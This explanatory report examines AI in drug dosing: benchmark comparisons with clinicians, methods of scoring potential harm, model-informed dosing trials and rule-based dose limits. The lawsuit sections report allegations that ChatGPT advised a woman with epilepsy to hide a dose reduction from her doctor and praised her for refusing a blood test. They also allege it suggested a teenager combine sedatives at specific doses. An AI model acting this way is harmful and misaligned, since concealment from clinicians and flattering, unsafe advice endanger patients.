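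The models outscored the pharmacists in every part of the test, but scores varied more by question type than between the two groups. For the written answers, both groups had to find the error in a prescription and suggest what to do about it. The best model earned less than half the marks, and the pharmacists did worse. Both groups were much better at recognising a right answer on a list than at producing one. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b was better at flagging NHS patients than at fixing their prescriptions. In an earlier comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 averaged 8.77 on questions about medicines, close to the pharmacists' 9.50, but on prescription review it scored 5.23 to their 9.90.

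The test conditions also suited the models. Pharmacists could not look things up, as they normally would. The questions came from Chinese training textbooks, which the models may have seen in training. An automatic program marked the written answers partly by how closely they resembled the textbook's, and gave zero if the type of error was wrong, even if a pharmacist's suggested change was sensible. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* concludes from the wider research that models still fall short of pharmacists' expertise.

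Textbook cases are written to have a right answer. Normand and colleagues looked for an equivalent in real records and could not find one. Within three months, 30.8% of medicines had changed after medication reviews that recorded a problem, compared with 30.2% after reviews that recorded none. Their clinician also disagreed with the standard indicators of risky prescribing in 22 of 73 cases. A model's score depends on the reference used, as it did with the anaesthetic limits in the previous section. Claude's antibiotic doses agreed with the experts' doses far more often than with Lexicomp's.

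Newer models would probably do better on all these tests. Chase and colleagues used models from 2023, and the secure NHS system could not run the largest models available in 2025. PhysicianBench, the test on realistic Stanford records, is the closest check on stronger models. Models in that test could search the record and place orders, which gpt-oss-120b could not do. The best model still failed about four in ten attempts at the endocrinology tasks.

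## How much harm wrong doses could do, and the cases reported so far

A chatbot that gets one dose in ten wrong may do little harm or may kill people, depending on which doses it gets wrong. Researchers estimate the harm by asking doctors or pharmacists what each wrong answer could do to a patient. Other evidence comes from court filings and news reports about people who acted on a chatbot's advice.

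### Turning a wrong answer into a harm score

Many hospitals grade medication errors with a nine-category index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Conditions could have led to an error, but none occurred |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C, D | The error reached the patient without causing harm; in D, staff had to monitor the patient or step in |
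| E, F | Temporary harm; in F, the patient needed a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | The error may have caused or contributed to a death |

The index describes events that have already happened. Studies of AI advice usually involve no patient or outcome, so raters must imagine someone following the advice and judge how bad the result could be and how likely it is. One way to combine the two is to multiply their scores.

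Suppose a woman with Addison's disease who takes 20 mg of hydrocortisone a day asks two chatbots what to do about a fever of 38.5 °C. A complete answer includes five points: double the hydrocortisone, continue until she recovers, return to the usual dose over a day or two, keep taking fludrocortisone, and inject hydrocortisone and get help if she cannot keep tablets down. Answer A omits the return to the usual dose, and answer B omits the injection. Each includes four of the five points, so both are 80% accurate.

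| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible result | An extra week on 40 mg a day | Adrenal crisis |
| Chance of that result | 30% | 5% |
| Severity weight | 1 (mild) | 24 (severe) |
| Chance × weight | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The chances are invented. The 5% is based on assuming that one feverish patient in ten starts vomiting and that, without the instruction, half of those keep taking tablets. The weights come from NOHARM, a benchmark described below, and with them answer B scores as four times as harmful as answer A. If severe harm had a weight of 5 instead of 24, answer B would score 0.25 and look slightly safer than answer A. A harm score therefore depends on a value judgement as well as on medical facts.

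Harm ratings also depend on who makes them. Two raters who call most answers harmless will often agree by chance, so researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, two pharmacists who each call 90% of answers harmless would agree on 82% of answers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44.

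### How NOHARM rates possible harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Unless stated otherwise, the results here come from the paper's July 2026 revision. The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including endocrinology. Physicians altered details such as exact ages and blood results so that nobody could identify the patients. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the right advice.

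The researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions that an answer might recommend for each case. Physicians helped condense these into 4,249 actions and checked that each was plausible. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

| Rating | Should the doctor do it? | Harm counted if the AI system gets it wrong |
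|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Yes | Severe, moderate or mild harm from leaving it out |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | No | Mild, moderate or severe harm from recommending it |

A harm counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise it was counted as moderate. This rule tends to keep the severe count low. If each physician had an independent 80% chance of recognising a truly severe harm, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time, and the remaining severe harms would be counted as moderate.

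Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. The study's definition of agreement allows the three ratings to differ by up to two points, so 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. The physicians thus largely agreed on what to do, but the figure is weaker evidence that they agreed on how dangerous it would be to do otherwise.

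A language model then compared each AI system's plan with the list. It agreed with physicians about which actions a plan covered (kappa 0.80) about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.78). The model often counted a step as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, which raises the harm count.

### What NOHARM found

The July version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Several of the clinical tools did better than the leading general-purpose models.

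Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing in every case. This produced potential severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system did. Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so 37% of cases contained a step that was dangerous to miss. If at least 80% of the worst AI system's severe errors were omissions, that system missed such a step in about 20% of all cases, or roughly half of the cases that had one.

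Scores on other tests are a poor guide to these errors among the best models, so they would do little to help a hospital choose the safer of two leading models. In an earlier version of the paper, scores on general and medical-knowledge tests typically explained 53% of the variation in severe-error rates across all the models, but only 9% among the better half.

The benchmark is less informative about doses. It divides actions into tests, medication, counselling, referral or follow-up, and procedures, and the medication group mixes dosing with other decisions, such as which drug to start. Leaving out any one group barely changed the systems' ranking, but this does not show how often they recommended dangerous doses. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. An instruction to inject hydrocortisone after vomiting could be classed as counselling, although for a patient with adrenal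 insufficiency it is part of the dosing regimen.

The main score also treats dosing errors crudely, giving half credit to a plan that names the right drug but a different dose or duration. One of the paper's examples of an action is the antibiotic nitrofurantoin at 100 mg twice a day for five days. A plan for 50 mg could get half credit, and so could a plan for 1,000 mg, unless the list included that overdose as a separate harmful action.

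Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24 because these weights kept the ranking of the systems stable. They did not ask patients whether one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

### How physicians compare

Wu and colleagues tested 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two using ordinary references without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 because it performed best with their short prompt in April 2026, but newer models have appeared since.

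The physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still well below the best models' own plans. The physicians often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's, because each included steps the other missed.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the physicians because the questions were chosen to be ones that a primary care doctor had wanted a specialist to answer. A doctor may also give routine advice in person without writing it in a plan, and the strict grader would count that advice as missing, although the instructions asked for complete plans. The score measures how well physicians write a specialist's reply to an unfamiliar case, which is only part of treating a patient safely.

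A second AI model can also check the first one's plan, but this helped only when the final reviewer was a strong model. Having a model review another model's plan raised the score by 2.6 percentage points more than having it review its own, presumably because different models make different mistakes.

### Other ways to score harm

*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from commission and omission separately in 60 scenarios. On its omission scale, which runs from 0 to 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 in ten "golden hour" scenarios, named after the first hour of an emergency. It averaged 1.8 in nine scenarios about harm reduction (making a risky situation less dangerous) and reached the maximum of 4 in one of them. Anthropic's Opus averaged 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. An overall average would hide GPT-5.2's weakness in harm reduction. Most scenarios had only one response per model, so the individual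 scores are rough.

Physicians' ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces them with a jury of language models that grades answers on seven dimensions, including psychological and economic harm. This makes it practical to grade far more answers. But the models can share a gap in knowledge. If all the models miss that vomiting makes steroid tablets useless, the whole jury will approve answer B above.

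All these scores measure potential harm. Wu and colleagues warn that theirs are indicators for a selected set of cases, not rates of real events. Several things have to happen before a bad plan injures someone. Suppose 10% of an AI system's plans leave out a critical step. If the doctor fails to supply that step in a fifth of those cases, and the omission injures one in ten of those patients, then 0.2% of all patients are harmed. Patients who use a chatbot at home have no doctor to supply the missing step, so 1% of them would be harmed if the other numbers stayed the same.

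### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with severe epilepsy who lived in Seattle, died in February 2026 after reducing her dose of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. Teddy Rosenbluth of the New York Times reported on her death the same day, in an article that The Straits Times republished as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

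EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the fullest public summary of the complaint. According to the complaint, Wan took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day and worried that it affected her speech. Amazon had told her that it was eliminating her job, and she wanted to speak more fluently in interviews. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model she was using, gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January.

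Wan saw a doctor on 29 January. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had advised her not to mention the dose reduction. She declined a blood test to measure her lamotrigine level, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her for declining. The Straits Times also reports that the chatbot helped her cut the dose and reassured her about warning signs, and it cites doctors who considered this unsafe.

| Point | Basis |
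|---|---|
| Wan died on or about 12 February 2026 | The complaint and news reports |
| The cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy | The county medical examiner, according to the complaint |
| Her lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14 | A laboratory result quoted in the complaint |
| ChatGPT planned the reduction and advised her to hide it from her doctor | Allegation by her parents |
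| The reduction contributed to her death | Allegation by her parents; no court has ruled on it |

The low blood level is consistent with a large dose reduction. If Wan followed the alleged plan, she would have reached zero around 10 February, about two days before she died. Poorly controlled seizures raise the risk of sudden death in epilepsy, so the reduction could plausibly have contributed. But such deaths also happen to people who take their medicine as prescribed. The blood level and cause of death don't show what would have happened if she had stayed on 400 mg, or whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT, since she already had her own reasons for wanting to.

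The 25-day plan was not obviously too fast. The US label for Lamictal, a brand of lamotrigine, calls for stopping in stages over at least two weeks, generally by cutting the dose by about half each week, so a test that checked only the plan's speed could have marked it correct. But the label's schedule is for patients who have a good reason to stop. It does not mean that someone with severe epilepsy can safely go without the drug, and her doctor could not judge whether she could without knowing about the reduction.

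OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The lawsuit, which includes negligence and product-liability claims, also alleges that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

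### An earlier lawsuit over an overdose

The second reported death involved recreational use. Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, died on 31 May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. They allege that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). They allege it also suggested he could add Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness.

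Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health* adds that ChatGPT allegedly suggested specific doses of Xanax and did not urge the teen to get urgent care. If that is true, the advice contained errors of both commission and omission. A toxicology report found alcohol as well as Xanax and kratom. Alcohol and Xanax can both slow breathing, so a dose of Xanax that someone would survive by itself can be fatal with alcohol.

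Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* states as fact that Nelson died after following ChatGPT's advice, but Tech Justice Law is among those representing the parents. In their complaint, the parents also accuse OpenAI of removing safety measures to keep users engaged, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). OpenAI again replied that the conversations involved an older version of ChatGPT that the public can no longer use.

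Both lawsuits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about how current models would answer. Harm from current models would probably also take time to become public, because the Nelson lawsuit came almost a year after the death and the Wan lawsuit more than eight months after.

### Warnings from safety organisations

ECRI, an independent US patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of the top ten health technology hazards for 2026. According to 24x7, a trade publication on medical equipment, ECRI chose it because people increasingly use chatbots for health decisions, although nobody has validated them for that purpose and regulators do not treat them as medical devices. ECRI also said that chatbots give confident answers even when the answers are unreliable. It cited an OpenAI analysis which found that more than 40 million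 people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information.

The dangerous chatbot answer that 24x7 describes was about electrosurgery, which uses electric current to cut tissue, and not about a drug. In a test, ECRI asked the chatbot whether staff could place the return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said they could. That placement could burn a patient, but nobody was hurt because this was a test.

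ECRI chooses its topics through expert review of incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests. First place reflects a judgement about which problem most needs attention, so it doesn't show that chatbots injured more people than the second hazard, a sudden loss of hospitals' electronic systems. ECRI advises users to verify a chatbot's information with a knowledgeable source, but this would have helped Wan only if she had told her doctor about the plan.

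France's medicines agency, ANSM, has warned specifically about AI advice on drugs in *Médicaments et traitements*, whose full title translates as "Medicines and treatments: beware, advice from an AI can be dangerous".

### Patients who say chatbots help

The journalist Annie Lennon reports in *European patients turn to AI chatbots for medical guidance amid healthcare gaps* that Hilary Hodge, who has severe asthma and adrenal insufficiency, uses ChatGPT as "a thought partner" to prepare for appointments and manage her condition. Hodge calls it "fantastically helpful". The article also includes the complaint that many doctors know little about adrenal insufficiency.

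Some evidence supports that complaint. In the Brazilian survey described earlier, 41% of endocrinologists wrongly said patients should not learn to inject themselves. A chatbot that prompts someone to ask for an injection kit could save a life. When a patient uses the chatbot to prepare for an appointment, a doctor can also correct a wrong dose before the patient takes it.

Hodge's account shows that one patient values the help, but it doesn't show whether the advice was right. A person can be satisfied with dangerous advice until something goes wrong. Wan, who trusted ChatGPT with decisions about her medicine, might well have called it helpful too in January 2026.

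### Why the cases do not give a rate

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many people changed a dose after using a chatbot and how many of them were harmed as a result. Neither number is available. ECRI's figure of 40 million people a day covers every kind of health question to ChatGPT. In the Rock Health survey, 18% of users who acted on a chatbot's health answer adjusted their medication, but the total number of people who act on such answers is unknown.

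A single reported death could fit very different death rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1% of the 40 million people ask about changing a dose. That would be 400,000 questions a day, or 146 million a year. If these led to one death in a year and a newspaper reported it, the rate would be one death per 146 million questions. If newspapers reported only one death in a thousand, the rate would be about one per 146,000.

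Many cases are probably never reported. An emergency doctor who treats a seizure or an adrenal crisis may not ask about chatbots, and a patient may not mention one. Milder harm, such as dizziness from a blood-pressure tablet taken twice, is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The Wan and Nelson cases became public because someone died and the parents sued. Lawyers select the messages that best support their case, so a complaint may not represent the whole conversation.

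Other errors inflate the count. When someone dies after using a chatbot, the conversation can look like the cause even if the person had already decided to change the dose or would have died anyway. Millions of people use chatbots every day, so some will, by coincidence, fall seriously ill soon afterward.

Benefits are even harder to see. If a patient with adrenal insufficiency doubles her hydrocortisone on a chatbot's advice and recovers from flu at home, there is no death to investigate and no reason to contact the press. A better study would follow a large group of people who ask chatbots about their doses and compare their hospital admissions and deaths with those of similar patients who do not. The comparison group would have to include people who ask nobody, because leaving a dose unchanged can also be fatal.

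## Dosing systems built on drug references, patient models and fixed limits

A chatbot working from memory has to recall the dosing rule, pick out the patient's details and do the arithmetic, all as it generates text. Developers can use three other designs, each of which removes some errors and leaves others. They can give the chatbot a drug reference to answer from, replace it with a mathematical model that learns from the patient's own blood tests, or limit it to reading the notes while ordinary code calculates the dose and blocks any dose outside fixed limits.

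### Answering from a drug reference

A retrieval system answers from a library, such as a publisher's drug reference or a hospital's own protocols. The developer splits the library into short passages, and search software finds the ones most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. But if one passage gives the standard dose and the next gives a lower dose for patients with kidney disease, the search may return only the first.

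Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, avoided this problem by leaving out the search. Their chatbot serves a clinic in Singapore that prepares about 120 patients a day for surgery. The researchers condensed the clinic's 35 protocols from more than 400 pages to 35,634 words and put the whole text into the prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced. Staff paste in the patient's details and get an answer or a plan, including which medicines to stop before the operation.

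Five nurses and five junior doctors tried the chatbot on 80 questions from their own work. They had to make each decision before seeing the chatbot's answer, so the answer could not affect anyone's care. The chatbot answered 78 of the 80 questions correctly. In two cases a user had pasted a heading without any patient details, and the chatbot asked for them instead of guessing.

The researchers then asked every question twice more. The chatbot got one wrong all three times, telling staff to stop the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery. The protocol required stopping it three days before, because patients on empagliflozin and related drugs, called SGLT2 inhibitors, can develop a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood even when their blood sugar looks normal. The prompt included the correct rule for all SGLT2 inhibitors but gave only dapagliflozin as an example. When the researchers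 reworded the rule to name empagliflozin and include all other drugs in the family, all three new answers were correct.

The paper's reported accuracy of 97.9% includes those three corrected answers, so it partly reflects a retest on a question the researchers had just fixed. It also counts 240 answers to 80 questions as separate tests. With 78 of 80 questions answered correctly at the first attempt, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 9%. Only 12 questions asked for a management plan, so the study provides less evidence about medicines than its size suggests.

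Wolters Kluwer's *AI-powered drug dosing requires trust, integration, and innovation* (2026) describes a commercial product, UpToDate Expert AI. In 2026 the company added dosing answers for US users, drawn from its drug reference, Lexidrug, which clinicians and pharmacists write and update. The company says the tool makes clear when there is too little evidence for a recommendation. It quotes a doctor who liked being able to see and change the assumptions behind an answer. This is useful because a clinician can't correct an assumption, such as normal kidney function, without seeing it. The company gives no accuracy figures.

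Hambrick and colleagues tested antibiotic doses for three patients with failing kidneys, and their results suggest a limit to what even a perfect lookup could achieve. OpenEvidence, another retrieval tool, matched the researchers' own doses more often than it matched those in Lexicomp (now Lexidrug). The two sets of doses must therefore have differed for at least one patient, and a system that reproduced Lexicomp exactly would have recommended a dose that these specialists rejected.

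### The right passage for the wrong patient

A doctor might ask a retrieval tool for the sick-day dose for an adult who takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day and has a temperature of 38.5 °C. The tool finds a passage with instructions to double the dose when the temperature is above 38 °C. It recommends 30 mg a day and cites the passage correctly.

If the patient is the man described earlier, whose usual dose fell after he started crinecerfont, 30 mg is too little. The expert panel advises about 50 to 100 mg for patients like him. The search missed that advice because the question did not mention crinecerfont. It would also miss relevant advice if the doctor left out that the patient is vomiting and needs an injection.

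The cited passage does say to double the dose, so opening the citation does not reveal the mistake. The doctor has to check whether the passage applies to this patient. A tool could help by collecting information about vomiting and recent dose changes before it searches, either from the user or from the medical record.

### Predicting a drug level, then correcting the prediction

Model-informed dosing relies on measurements more than on text. It starts from a simple relation:

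maintenance dose rate = clearance × target concentration

When the level is steady, the drug enters the body as fast as it leaves, so multiplying the clearance in litres per hour by the target in milligrams per litre gives the milligrams needed per hour. (For tablets, the result has to be divided by the fraction that the body absorbs.)

Suppose a patient needs vancomycin by continuous drip, with a target blood level of 20 mg/L. The program uses the patient's age, weight and creatinine to predict a clearance of 4 litres an hour, which is typical of similar patients. The dose rate is 4 × 20 = 80 mg an hour, or 1,920 mg a day. The next day the laboratory measures a level of 30 mg/L. If that level is steady, the patient's actual clearance is 80 ÷ 30, or 2.67 litres an hour.

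The program moves only part of the way towards the new figure, depending on how reliable each estimate is. A simplified version of the calculation is:

new clearance = predicted^(1 − w) × measured^w

Here w, the weight given to the measurement, is the variance between patients divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement. If clearance varies by about 30% among similar patients and a measurement is typically off by 15%, w is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.0225), or 0.8. The new clearance is 4^0.2 × 2.67^0.8, about 2.9 litres an hour. Multiplying by 20 mg/L gives 58 mg an hour, so the program recommends about 1,400 mg a day. Real programs estimate several quantities together and can use a drug level measured before it has become steady.

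The calculation is most vulnerable to errors in its data. If the 30 mg/L reading came from a contaminated sample and the true level was 20 mg/L, the original dose was right. The patient's clearance is still 4 litres an hour, so 1,400 mg a day gives an exposure of 1,400 ÷ 4 = 350 mg·h/L, below the usual minimum of 400.

The dosing software used in a trial at two Belgian hospitals also warns about duplicate doses and about weights, creatinine results or drug levels outside the expected range (Van Wynsberge, Grootaert and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion*). The trial's final report, published under the same title (Deschepper, 2026), describes a vancomycin level of 28 mg/L that was probably too high because a nurse had not flushed the line before taking blood. The software flagged the level, and the staff left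 it out of the calculation.

Other problems in the trial were harder for software to detect. One infusion meant to last 24 hours finished in 12. Another stopped for 22 hours, and nobody recorded why. The program calculates from the doses staff report giving. A range check also misses plausible mistakes, such as typing a weight of 58 kg as 85 kg.

### From simulated patients to randomised trials

Researchers have tested dosing models in several ways, and some tests are much stronger evidence than others.

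| Drug | Kind of test | With the software | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine | Simulated patients | Hormone levels moved towards target and stayed stable | None |
| Levothyroxine | Fit to 1,864 past records | Average error of 9.4 micrograms a day | None |
| Levothyroxine | Before and after, 529 patients | 52% on target at first check | 11% |
| Insulin | Randomised, 149 patients | Blood sugar in range 76.4% of the time | 73.6% |
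| Vancomycin | Randomised, 155 patients | 72.4% on target on the third day | 47.3% |
| Other antibiotics, intensive care | Randomised, 388 patients | Median stay of 10 days | 8 days |

Levothyroxine replaces thyroid hormone and stays in the body for weeks, so each dose change takes a month or more to assess. Ingle and Sonwane (2026), in *Smart thyroid-regulated drug delivery systems*, cite a pooled analysis in which only 34% of patients had normal hormone levels at their first check after thyroid removal. A better first dose could spare a patient months of dose adjustments.

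Sharma, Riedmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware LSTM–MPC framework for personalized levothyroxine dosing in Hashimoto’s thyroiditis*, built a controller that predicts the patient's hormone level, compares it with a personal target and chooses a dose within set limits. They trained the predictor on data from a thyroid simulator and tested the controller on patients from the same simulator. They varied the simulated patients' biology, but the simulator normally sets absorption at 88% of each tablet, while Ingle and Sonwane give a range of 60% to 80%. If an assumption like this is wrong, the test will not reveal it, because the training data contain the same error.

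In *Developing a machine learning-based predictive model for levothyroxine dosage estimation*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2025) used real records from one Vietnamese hospital. The model's average error was 9.4 micrograms, which is small compared with the median dose of 62.5 micrograms. But the researchers included only patients who had reached their target within three months. They excluded the other 30%, for whom a good prediction would have been most useful.

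The model may also have learned local habits, since about 95% of these patients took their tablets after meals, which reduces absorption. The few who took them before meals needed about 10 micrograms less, so the model's doses could be too high where most people take levothyroxine on an empty stomach. *From Patient Selection to Surveillance* (Obrycka, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of AI in radioactive iodine treatment, some of them on levothyroxine doses, and found that few had tested their models at other hospitals.

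### The two-centre levothyroxine study

In *A predictive model for L-T4 dose in postoperative DTC after RAI therapy*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) went further and gave patients the doses their model recommended. The patients had been treated for thyroid cancer with surgery and radioactive iodine. They needed enough levothyroxine to suppress TSH, a pituitary hormone that can stimulate any remaining cancer cells. The model used age, height, weight, haemoglobin and two measures of body size calculated from height and weight.

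At two hospitals in Tianjin, 263 patients started on the model's dose in 2021 and 2022. They took an average of 63 days to reach the target, compared with 116 days for 266 patients whose doctors had chosen the dose in 2019 and 2020. By the second check, 86% of the patients on the model's dose were on target, compared with 53% of the earlier group.

The model may explain less of the improvement than these figures suggest. Doctors had started earlier patients of normal build on 100 micrograms a day. For someone of the group's average weight, 68 kg, that is just under 1.5 micrograms per kilogram, the bottom of the guideline range the researchers quote. The model's doses averaged about 118 micrograms. Starting everyone on that dose might have produced much of the same improvement without a model, but the study did not test this.

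The researchers also excluded 61 patients, 33 for not keeping to treatment or follow-up and 28 because they needed more cancer treatment or had other poor results. Counting all 61 as failures would lower the success rate at the first check from 52% to 42%, still far above 11%. The model's training data list an average body surface area of 2.36 square metres, although the patients' average height and weight imply about 1.8. This may be a misprint. If not, the model learned from wrong values of the input it relied on most.

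### Insulin

Insulin suits this method because its effect on blood sugar is measurable within hours. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. Either the software or senior specialists set the insulin doses for five days. The main measure was the share of time that patients' blood sugar was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

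The trial tested whether the software was at most 6 percentage points worse than the specialists. The software did 2.7 points better, with a plausible range from 2.7 points worse to 8 points better. It therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists, but the trial did not show that it was better.

Physicians reviewed every recommendation during their morning rounds and accepted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the software together with a doctor. If any of the eight doses they changed was dangerous, removing the doctor would have changed the result. Nobody had severely low blood sugar, but with about 75 patients in the software group, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 4% over five days. The trial also excluded people with severe infections or kidney disease, whose insulin needs can change quickly.

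University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a longer trial, which randomised 30 people for 16 weeks. Those who got weekly dose advice from an algorithm raised their time in range from 54.1% to 75.3%. In the comparison group it rose from 50.2% to 55.3%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026). The algorithm group's extra gain of 16 points equals nearly four more hours in range each day. But that group also used continuous glucose monitors, while the comparison group checked their own blood sugar, so some of the benefit may have come from the monitors.

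*Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* describes a six-month trial from 2020 in 108 people aged 10 to 21 who used insulin pumps. Automated dose advice was again no worse than physicians' advice, and the group that received it had fewer severe adverse events.

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin published between 2020 and 2025. None showed an increase in severe low blood sugar or other serious harm. The trials were mostly small and short, and one had six participants. This is still the best evidence described here for any kind of AI dosing. It comes from specialised software, most of which uses no language model.

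### Antibiotics

The Belgian vancomycin trial's main measure was whether patients had an exposure between 400 and 600 mg·h/L after two to three days of treatment. Of the patients whose doses came from the software, 72.4% did, compared with 47.3% under standard care. The software group also spent more of their treatment in that range (70% against 43%) and needed fewer dose changes.

Much of the gap may come from the choice of target. With a continuous drip, a day's exposure is 24 times the steady level, so the trial's target exposure of 400 to 600 corresponds to a level of about 17 to 25 mg/L. For severe infections, standard care at Ghent University Hospital aimed for 25 to 30 mg/L, an exposure of 600 to 720, so a doctor who followed that protocol perfectly would nearly always have missed the trial's target. Among patients with the lower standard target of 20 to 25 mg/L, Deschepper found no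 significant difference between the software and standard care.

Vancomycin doses are limited to protect the kidneys, and there were seven cases of kidney injury in each group. The trial was too small to determine whether the risk of kidney injury differed between the groups. It had fewer than 80 patients per group, and reliably detecting a halving of a 9% injury rate would take about 480. Deschepper also mentions a trial in severely ill children, published in 2026, in which fewer patients had kidney injury with model-informed dosing, though the difference could have been due to chance.

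Results in intensive care are more discouraging. Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues (2022), in *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients*, randomised patients at eight Dutch hospitals. For one group, laboratory staff measured drug levels, software fitted a model to them, and the patient's doctor received a dosing recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in length of stay in intensive care or in deaths within 28 days, which were 26.5% with the software and 24.6% without it.

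The software had little chance to help because treatment lasted only about four days. Staff took the first blood sample about 20 hours after treatment began, and the recommendation could take another 12 hours. The first recommendation was a new dose for only 38% of patients, and by the third day about 60% of each group were on target. Kidney function can also change so fast in intensive care that an estimate is wrong a day later.

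*Dose individualisation of antibiotics in critically ill patients with inflammation* summarises a later analysis, which linked model-informed dosing to higher mortality in the sickest patients and suggested a benefit for patients who got a recommendation within 24 hours. The researchers had not designed the trial to compare these groups, so both findings need testing in another trial.

Faster software put more patients on target, but a benefit to patients remains unproven. *Cost-effectiveness of data driven personalised antibiotic dosing in critically ill patients* covers a trial in which 69% of patients were on target with bedside software dosing, compared with 48% under usual care. Mortality was 42% in the software group and 49% in the usual-care group. This difference could easily have been due to chance. If it were real, the software would save one life for every 14 patients treated.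 The researchers do not recommend adopting the system as used in the trial.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a cefepime program, built with data from 680 patients, whose predicted drug levels had a median bias of only 4%. Accurate predictions help a patient only if the better dose arrives in time, staff give it correctly, and the dosing target affects recovery.

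No blood test shows whether a hydrocortisone dose is right, so this method lacks the measurement it needs. Even if there were a test, there would be no time to wait for the result in an emergency. Simple rules that software applies every time suit stress dosing better.

### Letting ordinary code calculate and block

A language model is good at reading messy notes, and ordinary code is good at applying a rule the same way each time. A system for sick-day hydrocortisone could divide the work like this:

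1. The language model fills in a form with the usual daily dose, temperature, any vomiting and any recent dose change.
2. If a box is empty, the code asks for the missing fact and gives no dose.
3. If the patient is vomiting, the code gives the instructions for injecting hydrocortisone and getting help, and no tablet dose.
4. Otherwise it calculates twice the usual dose or 40 mg a day, whichever is larger.
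5. It compares the result with a minimum and a maximum and blocks anything outside them.

For a patient with a fever who normally takes 15 mg, this gives 40 mg. The code has the same gaps as the guideline it is based on, so the man on crinecerfont would also get 40 mg, which is too low by his panel's advice, unless the programmers had written a separate rule for recent dose reductions.

Most dose limits are maximums. Suppose someone mistakenly orders 450 mg of intravenous paracetamol for a 6 kg baby who should get 45 mg. An adult limit of 1,000 mg would allow the order. A limit of 7.5 mg per kilogram would block it unless someone had recorded the baby's weight as 60 kg. If the order is correctly written for 45 mg but a nurse draws up 45 mL, checking the order can't catch the error.

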